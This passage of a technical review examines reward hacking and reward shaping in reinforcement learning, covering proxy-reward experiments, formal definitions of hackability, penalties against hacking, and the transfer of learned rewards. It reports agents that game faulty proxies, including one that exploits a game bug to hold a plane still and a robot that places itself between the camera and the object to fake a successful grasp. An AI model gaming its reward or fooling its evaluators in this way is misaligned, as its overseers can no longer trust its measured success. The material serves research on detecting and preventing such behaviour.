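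| Environment | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True reward fell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalty too small | Misweighting | No |
| Traffic | Lane-change penalty too small | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |
| COVID | Health cost too small | Misweighting | No |
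| COVID | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Penalty for jerky movement too small | Misweighting | No |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting | Ontological | No |
| Glucose | Health risk instead of cost | Ontological | Yes, gradually |

The main experiments varied the number of parameters in the agent's networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. When the proxy reward was average speed, small networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic. Networks above a certain size stopped the car on the ramp instead. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the highway no longer had to slow down, but it made the waiting car's commute extremely long. The change was hard to predict from the results of smaller networks.

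Other kinds of capability had similar effects. In traffic, finer control over acceleration left the proxy return about the same but lowered the true reward. In Riverraid, longer training with the smaller movement penalty first raised both rewards and then lowered the true reward, although larger networks hadn't caused a drop.

The other Riverraid proxy rewarded the agent for staying alive and shooting as little as possible, while the true reward was the game score. Larger networks usually flew better, survived longer and scored more by passing checkpoints, so the faulty proxy did no harm. But some agents earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running.

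Pan and colleagues deliberately made the proxies faulty, so the failure of five out of nine isn't an estimate of how often ordinary rewards fail. In most cases, the proxy was positively correlated with the true reward, even when optimising it caused harm. Checking the correlation early in training would therefore have given false reassurance.

Three detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a trusted smaller network to identify bad policies without using the true reward. A perfect detector would always give a problematic policy a higher warning score than an acceptable one, and a useless detector would do so half the time. The three detectors did so between 45% and 89% of the time, and each fell below 60% on at least one of the five tests.

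*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) explains a similar pattern theoretically. Under its assumptions, a proxy with only limited information about the true reward can help an agent whose capabilities are sufficiently constrained, but a sufficiently capable agent that maximises such a proxy causes a catastrophe.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

A designer might hope to find a proxy that stays safe however well the agent optimises it. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what this would require. Let J₁ and J₂ be a policy's average returns under two rewards. The rewards are hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

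J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot only chooses which rooms to clean. This proxy can rate a better choice the same as a worse one, but it never rates the worse one higher. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both other rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

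The safe proxy becomes hackable once the robot can choose at random which rooms to clean. Suppose it starts by cleaning each room half the time, then changes to cleaning the attic 60% of the time and the kitchen 30% of the time. The average proxy return rises by 0.1 and the average true return falls by 0.1.

The same thing happens in general because a policy's return is a sum of the rewards for each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits them, with later visits counting for less. If two rewards don't rank all policies identically, some small shift in these visits raises one return and lowers the other. A policy that can adjust its action probabilities continuously can make that shift. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over all such policies, an unhackable pair must either rank all policies identically or include a reward that treats them all as equal. The same holds over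 only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. With a finite set of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist, as with the robot's first proxy.

Potential-based shaping with a fixed potential meets this strict standard because it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best. Most other shaping rewards are hackable in this sense, whether a person or an algorithm created them.

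Skalse and colleagues' definition counts a reward as hackable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order, even if no learner would ever find them, so an agent won't necessarily hack a hackable reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the definition also doesn't establish whether the policy an agent learns is beneficial or harmful. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict, but they chose it partly because optimisers are unpredictable. They recount that better optimisation in HalfCheetah produced a cartwheeling gait with such a high return that it broke the simulator. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy separately.

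### Proxies that work for familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a less demanding definition based on a reference, or base, policy, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition excludes rewards that were never sensible proxies, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and sets a clear threshold for failure.

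Their main theorem limits the damage an agent can do by departing from the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. The term χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the states and actions they visit. Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1. If χ² = 1, the true gain is at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. If χ² = 4, the lower bound is −0.25, so the true reward may be lower than under the base policy.

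The theorem suggests subtracting a penalty proportional to √χ² from the proxy return, with a larger penalty when the correlation is weaker. Language-model training usually penalizes differences in action probabilities instead. In the glucose simulator, giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action but eventually takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A penalty on differences in visited states accounts for this.

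Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in three of Pan's environments, a gridworld and a language-model task. In the gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes, but the proxy also pays it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five seeds, where higher (less negative) is better:

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
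|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on visited states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

The penalty on visited states and actions prevented reward hacking in all four environments. It closed 84% of the gap between the base policy and a policy trained on the true reward in traffic and 86% in glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way, although the method worked over a fairly wide range of strengths.

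The glucose results also depend heavily on which reward the researchers define as the true one. Here the true reward is the patient's health and the proxy favours saving money on insulin, whereas Pan and colleagues had treated the patient's cost as the true reward and health risk as the proxy.

The main limitation for shaping is that the method needs a base policy that already does something useful. When rewards are sparse, an untrained agent almost never succeeds, and the penalty discourages the unfamiliar behaviour the agent needs to try. The method is therefore better suited to improving a working policy than to finding a first success. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same framework.

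### Does learning the shaping reward remove the problem?

An algorithm that learns a shaping reward can avoid some human mistakes, such as a wrong reference point on a brick. But it has to learn from a score, data or a pretrained model, and any of these can be wrong. For the most part, learning moves the problem. The available safeguards cover different faults:

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it leaves uncorrected |
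|---|---|---|
| Potential form | Profit from repeating a shaping bonus | Faults in the task reward |
| Outer loop on the task score | Shaping that lowers the score | Faults in the score, and harm before the first success |
| Regularisation | Behaviour far from a trusted policy | Faults in the trusted policy |
| Retraining the reward model | Errors in states the agent has newly reached | Errors that the labels share |
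| Visual review | Success by unintended means | Anything the video doesn't show |

The bicycle rider and the agents that piled up small rewards exploited bonuses they could collect repeatedly. A learned reward can have the same flaw, but using it as a potential removes the flaw. In Müller and Kudenko's tests, the same kind of learned reward hurt performance on five of seven robot tasks when added directly, and on none when used as a potential.

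An agent can get caught in a loop even when the reward is not misspecified. Pan and colleagues list agents in Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist that circled for small repeated rewards as cases of reward hacking, but they also call the loops suboptimal. If the agents would have scored more by playing on, they were stuck in a local optimum, and potential-based shaping would not necessarily have gotten them out.

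**Rewards for staying alive.** A survival bonus can make wandering forever worth more than finishing the task, even though an agent must stay alive to finish. In the corridor with γ = 0.99, any bonus above about 0.01 per step does this. A constant offset in a reward learned from comparisons can cause the same problem.

An outer loop that evaluates agents by task score can detect this, since an agent that never finishes scores nothing. The Riverraid plane that stayed motionless at the start would also have scored low. The evidence that outer loops then correct the fault is mixed. In the Cartpole tests, learned weights reversed a harmful shaping reward but failed to cancel a random one. Selecting among whole reward functions is cruder but often sufficient, since a search like Eureka's can discard a candidate that agents gamed, provided the gaming lowered the task score.

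Designers can also remove the agent's control over episode length, as Christiano and colleagues did in their MuJoCo tests. For driving, Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty, so that the agent doesn't learn to stay parked, and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. This shaping is temporary, and the agent finishes training on the true reward.

An agent trained on a learned reward model learns to reach states that the model scores too highly. Pan and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues on Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which agents trained against a frozen reward model eventually got high predicted scores but low actual ones.

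Retraining the reward model adds labels from the states the agent now visits. Christiano and colleagues saw endless Pong rallies when they did not retrain. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a guarantee for a related approach that uses feedback to correct an existing proxy. Under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward earns at least as much true reward as a reference policy. This rules out hacking in Laidlaw and colleagues' sense, but the guarantee is of little use if the reference policy is poor.

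*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* weakens the agent's updates where the reward is likely to be wrong. This could help when the model's uncertainty is high, but a single wrong score, like the one Gemini Robotics-ER gave for the toy monkey held above the towel, includes no measure of uncertainty.

A safeguard can prevent reward hacking simply by preventing learning. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a comparison that would reveal this. It adds false reward sources to Reacher, Ant and HalfCheetah, as if a sensor had malfunctioned, and compares the protected agent over ten seeds with the same learner without protection, an agent trained on the true reward, and an agent that keeps its pretrained policy without further learning. A useful safeguard has to outperform both the unprotected agent and the one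 that stopped learning. In most of the experiments, the method evaluates behaviour using the simulator's true dynamics, which would be hard to provide for a real robot.

Methods that take the task score as given cannot correct errors or omissions in it. In *Understanding Reward Shaping in Planning*, Shuhailo, Ghaffari and colleagues (2026) trained PPO with nine reward designs on problems from a 2023 planning competition. They wanted agents to satisfy as many subgoals as possible and, among equally good plans, to prefer the shortest. A reward based only on the final state doesn't favor shorter plans unless future rewards are discounted. Adding a potential raised the share of solved problems only from 40.4% to 41.6%, and the plans were often much longer. A potential that perfectly preserved the original reward's ranking of plans would not have added a preference for shorter ones.

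Constraints can compensate for what a reward leaves out. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) describes a cleaning robot whose proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor. A DQN agent trained on the sensor's readings found two ways to exploit the difference between those readings and what the robot had cleaned. The remedy adds a cost signal and limits how much cost the agent may incur. In this environment, an exact equation links the proxy, the true reward and the cost, so a strict limit guarantees a minimum true performance. But the designer has to know which behaviour to count as a cost. Laidlaw and colleagues make the same objection to constraints in general, which they say shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

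Visual review needs less foresight because a reviewer can object to behaviour that nobody predicted. In RDA's tests, visual review improved the instruction ratings more than any other part of the method, though those ratings also came from a language model. The reviewer is also limited to what the camera shows. Skalse and colleagues recount a case from 2017 in which a robot placed itself between the camera and the object it was meant to grasp, and the reward model scored this as success.

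## Whether a learned reward carries over to another learner or environment

A learned reward is more useful if people can reuse it, for example to train a larger network, try a newer algorithm or prepare a robot for a different floor. Reuse depends on whether the reward can train a new agent from scratch, work with a different learning algorithm, and still favour the right behaviour when the environment changes. Success on one of these doesn't imply success on the others.

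### Training a new agent from scratch

Searches like Eureka's train a new agent on every candidate reward, so they test whether each reward works for a new learner. Methods that learn the reward and the policy together don't test this. The agent may have learned to stand from an early version of the reward and to run from a later one, and the final version may no longer teach a new agent to stand.

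In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether rewards learned from comparisons carry over to new agents. They followed the method of Christiano and colleagues, except that a program made the comparisons using the true reward. They then froze the learned reward, trained new agents on it alone and scored them under the true reward. They call the new agents relearners and the original agent, which trained alongside the reward, the sampler.

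In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues used 2,000 comparisons in every run but varied the sampler's total training from one million to eight million steps. For each training length, they learned ten rewards and trained five relearners on each reward. Longer sampler training improved the samplers' performance but worsened the relearners' performance.

Their explanation is that a longer-trained sampler produces narrower data. The comparisons were collected in 50 rounds of about 40. Suppose the sampler needs 800,000 steps to perform well. With one million steps in total, it trains for 20,000 steps per round, so about 40 rounds, or 1,600 comparisons, show it performing badly. With eight million, it trains for 160,000 steps per round, so only about five rounds, or 200 comparisons, do. The reward model then learns to distinguish between good performances but learns little about how to get from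 bad to good, which an untrained learner needs. The data from a run with eight million steps consisted mostly of high-reward clips. The explanation is still a hypothesis because the experiment varied the amount of training, not the data directly.

A different fault appeared in a gridworld with two rooms. The true reward favours staying in the inside room, so the samplers rarely visited the outside room, and the comparisons contained little information about it. The reward network sometimes gave cells in the outside room higher values than any cell in the inside room. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. A weak learning algorithm can't explain these failures, because McKinney and colleagues calculated a nearly optimal policy for each learned reward directly.

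Averaging five reward networks solved the problem in this gridworld. Every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler, and the samplers' own results hardly changed. Averaging helps because the networks rarely overestimate the same cell. If inside cells are worth 10 and one network wrongly gives an outside cell 30 while the other four give it 0, the average is 6, so the agent stays inside.

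Longer sampler training didn't hurt the relearners in a smaller gridworld, and McKinney and colleagues caution that all their environments were simple. Their relearners also trained without a task reward. If the same reward network had been used as a potential, it couldn't have kept rewarding an agent for standing in the outside room.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports better results for hand-written proxy rewards that an algorithm corrected using feedback. New agents trained on the corrected rewards performed nearly optimally in the traffic, pandemic and glucose simulators. In the glucose simulator, however, performance deteriorated when the new agent trained for much longer than the agents used during the correction. The paper advises training new agents for the same number of steps as those earlier agents.

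### Switching the learning algorithm

People who write rewards by hand also test them with a particular algorithm and can fit the reward to it without noticing. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured how common this is. They also conducted the survey on trial and error that *Eureka* cites.

The test task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent isn't hungry. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. A reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

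Booth and colleagues let each number in the reward take nine values and removed combinations that were obviously wrong, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each reward and ranked the rewards by task score. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8, the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. Leaving ties aside, a reward that beat another at 0.99 also beat it at 0.8 only about 54% of the time. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. They also compared PPO, A2C, Q-learning and a variant of DQN on 107 rewards written by experts. Across the six pairs of algorithms, the correlation ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

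With one of the experts' rewards, the agent stayed fed for about 28 steps per episode using the DQN variant and 3 using A2C, averaged over 30 runs. The gap was wider in the original ten runs, with 46 steps for the DQN variant and almost none for A2C, probably because the researchers had picked this reward for the extreme difference between the two algorithms.

Chance also lowers the rank correlations. Scores vary between seeds, and many of the 5,196 rewards may be about equally good, so even two batches of runs with identical settings wouldn't rank them in the same order. The correlations probably overstate how much the ranking depends on the algorithm, but the rerun confirms that the algorithm's effect can be large.

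For both PPO and A2C, the task reward itself was the best of the 107 rewards, ahead of every reward the experts had shaped. In a separate study, Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. Every available algorithm could learn from the task reward, yet 97% of the experts shaped it.

The researchers classed 15 of 22 experts as having overfitted their reward, meaning that another reward the expert had tried did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This measure seems too broad. "Clearly better" meant 20,000 more points over 5,000 episodes, which is only 4 steps per episode, and one win in any of several comparisons was enough. The measure also doesn't require the chosen reward to have been better with the expert's own algorithm. Still, some cases are hard to dismiss. One expert rejected a reward that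 scored 138,092 with the DQN variant and submitted one that scored 1,031.

Learning the reward automatically doesn't remove this risk. LIRPG fits its reward to one learner even more directly, because the reward's gradient passes through that learner's update. LIRPG was also tuned separately for each Atari game.

### Training a reward on many beginners

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by some of the researchers behind LIRPG, aims to learn rewards that new agents can reuse. It trains a reward over many lifetimes, in each of which an agent starts with a random policy and trains for a fixed number of episodes on the learned reward alone. The outer loop adjusts the reward to raise the total task reward over the whole lifetime. To keep the computation manageable, the gradient covers only a limited number of policy updates, and a second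 network estimates the task reward from the rest of the lifetime.

This avoids the narrow data that McKinney and colleagues blamed for their failures, because the reward has to work for a beginner in every lifetime. It also reduces the short-sightedness of LIRPG's reward, which would steer an agent away from a difficult but better path, because an unsuccessful episode can still raise the lifetime total if the agent learns something from it.

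In the gridworld Random ABC, each new lifetime gives object A a value between −1 and 1, B a value between −0.5 and 0, and C a value between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to try A in one episode and C in another, then return to whichever was worth more, and it always discouraged B. It could do this because the reward network takes the agent's whole history as input, including the task rewards. In a harder gridworld, where the agent had to fetch a key before opening a box, agents trained on the task reward alone never learned to open one, while those with the learned reward explored almost optimally. That comparison doesn't count the many earlier lifetimes used to learn the reward.

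Zheng and colleagues then changed the agents in Random ABC. They reversed the controls, swapping left with right and up with down, or added four diagonal moves. They also gave Q-learning agents a reward learned with actor-critic agents. The reward remained useful in every case, because it depends on where the agent ends up and not on which action took it there. MAML and RL², which transfer a trained policy instead, did badly with reversed controls. When the agents were unchanged, RL² did better than the learned reward, since its policy had already been trained to move around the grid.

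The paper describes this as generalising to changed dynamics, but only the effects of the actions changed. The objects and the ranges of their values stayed the same. If B became the most valuable object, the reward would probably still steer agents away from it.

### When the environment changes

A learned reward can be wrong about a situation that never comes up in training. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three states. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks C above B. The agent still goes to A, so its behavior doesn't reveal the error. If A becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, the state the user likes least.

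*Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a learned reward that fails to carry over to a changed gridworld. The researchers trained a reward network to reproduce the true reward on an expert's behaviour, and its outputs matched closely. An analysis of which pixels affected the output suggested that the network had learned a different rule. In a changed gridworld with an object that destroys the goal, the learned reward would lead the agent to that object, and its true return would be zero.

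Hand-designed rewards fail in the same way. In Booth and colleagues' study, 83% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy was right when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% wrote one that also worked for opposite corners. One expert gave 0.5 for being hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for being both. On this expert's grid, the agent had to walk 3 steps from the water to the food in the easiest layout, with a 0.9³ ≈ 73% chance of arriving without becoming thirsty. In the hardest layout it had to walk 9 steps, and the chance fell to 0.9⁹ ≈ 39%. The best policy under this reward was then to stay by the water.

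*Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* presents GERS, a method meant to prevent such failures by choosing rewards by task score in separate validation environments. GERS trains PPO in one standard MuJoCo environment with a shaping reward that is a weighted sum of the state and action variables. The 25 validation environments differ in body mass and in friction or gravity. After a search of up to 100 rounds, with 60 candidate rewards per round, the researchers tested the final agent in 100 new environments. The table gives average returns over five trials.

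| Task | PPO, one environment | PPO, all 26 environments | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

The paper reports that none of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. With five trials per method, none could have been, because the smallest p-value the paper's test can produce is 2/252 ≈ 0.0079, above the corrected threshold of 0.00625. GERS reached that minimum against PPO on InvertedPendulum and Hopper, which means that GERS's worst trial beat PPO's best in both environments.

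It is less clear whether the shaping caused the improvement. The best agent in each round became the starting point for the next, so a full search chose among 6,000 short training runs. The paper acknowledges that the same selection with an unchanged reward might have produced much of the gain. The search also used up to 490 million training steps, compared with 30 million for plain PPO. The experiment tested the agent that came out of the search and didn't train a new one on the final reward, so it doesn't show that the reward can be reused.

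The opponent in a game is part of the environment, and in the capture-the-flag experiments of *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, the most useful hand-designed reward depended on the attacker. An edge reward kept the defender away from the edges of the field, and a pursuit reward drew it towards the attacker. The edge reward shortened training more when the attacker followed a fixed route through the middle. When the attacker dodged, staying away from the edges left gaps, and the pursuit reward worked better. Adding the two rewards together did worse against the dodging attacker than using either alone, until the researchers gave the edge reward about twice the weight of the pursuit reward.

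With the original slopes, shaping also lowered the defender's final score against the dodging attacker by about 20%. The paper cites potential-based shaping, but its formulas reward the defender at every step based on its current distance, so they aren't potential-based and could have changed the best policy.

Policies carried over poorly as well. A defender trained against one attacker scored much worse against the other, and shaping made little difference. But when the defender faced both attackers at random during training, it learned to play against both with the combined reward with doubled slopes. With the task reward alone, it still hadn't learned to do so after 800,000 steps. A single shaping reward could therefore work for both opponents if the agent trained against both.

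### Comparing two rewards without training

Training new agents in every possible environment is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to compare a learned reward with the true one directly. Subtracting one from the other doesn't work, because two rewards can have very different values and the same optimal policies. Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC, first removes any potential-based shaping by converting each reward R to a standard form:

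C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

S and S′ are random states, A is a random action, and E is the average over them. The distance between two rewards is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the converted rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance ranges from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones, and doesn't change when a reward is multiplied by a positive number.

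In the corridor with γ = 0.99 and Φ = cell/10, the step from cell 3 to cell 4 has a task reward of 0 and a shaped reward of 0.096. With all 11 cells equally likely, the standard form of the shaped reward is

0.096 + 0.184 − 0.286 − 0.085 = −0.091

The unshaped reward gives the same −0.091, so the shaping has disappeared.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one instead of the other, even in an environment with different dynamics, provided the sample includes the transitions that the optimal policies make there. The limit can be very loose. In the corridor, with every transition equally likely in the sample, the distance would have to be below about 0.00001 to guarantee anything. *STARC* (2023) proved that, for any distance built like EPIC, a small distance does not always guarantee a small loss relative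 to the range of possible returns. A large distance doesn't always mean failure either. In McKinney and colleagues' smaller gridworld, the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true reward grew when the sampler was trained for longer, but the relearners did no worse.

EPIC also gives a distance of zero between the task reward and the same reward with any potential-based shaping added, although a good potential can speed up learning and a bad one can slow it. EPIC can help check whether a reward has the right goal, but it can't predict which algorithm will learn quickly from it.

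The averages include transitions that can't happen, such as a jump from cell 3 to cell 9. A learned reward network will output a number for such a jump, even though its training data contained nothing like it. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) criticises EPIC for relying on these inaccurate values and proposes a distance, DARD, that uses more realistic transitions.

The alternative is to average only over the transitions in the data, but these are usually few. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) gives the example of a 10 × 10 grid, which has at least 10,000 possible transitions between pairs of cells. An agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC's shaping terms cancel only if the random next state has the same distribution whatever the current state is. When the data contain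 only real moves, the next state is always a neighbour of the current one, so its distribution changes from cell to cell and the terms don't cancel.

In the corridor, the shaped reward is 0.096 for a step right from cell 3 and −0.102 for a step left, a difference of 0.198. The task reward for both steps is zero, so the standard form should remove this difference. But if the averages include only steps to neighbouring cells, they are all close to zero and a difference of about 0.196 remains, which makes two equivalent rewards look very different.

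Nyanhongo and colleagues add further averages to the formula so that more of the shaping cancels when data are scarce. They found the resulting distance, SRRD, more reliable than EPIC in settings including Montezuma's Revenge and StarCraft II. In one experiment, they tested whether SRRD could be used to identify which agent had produced the behaviour from the inferred rewards. This is easier to check than whether a new agent would learn from those rewards.
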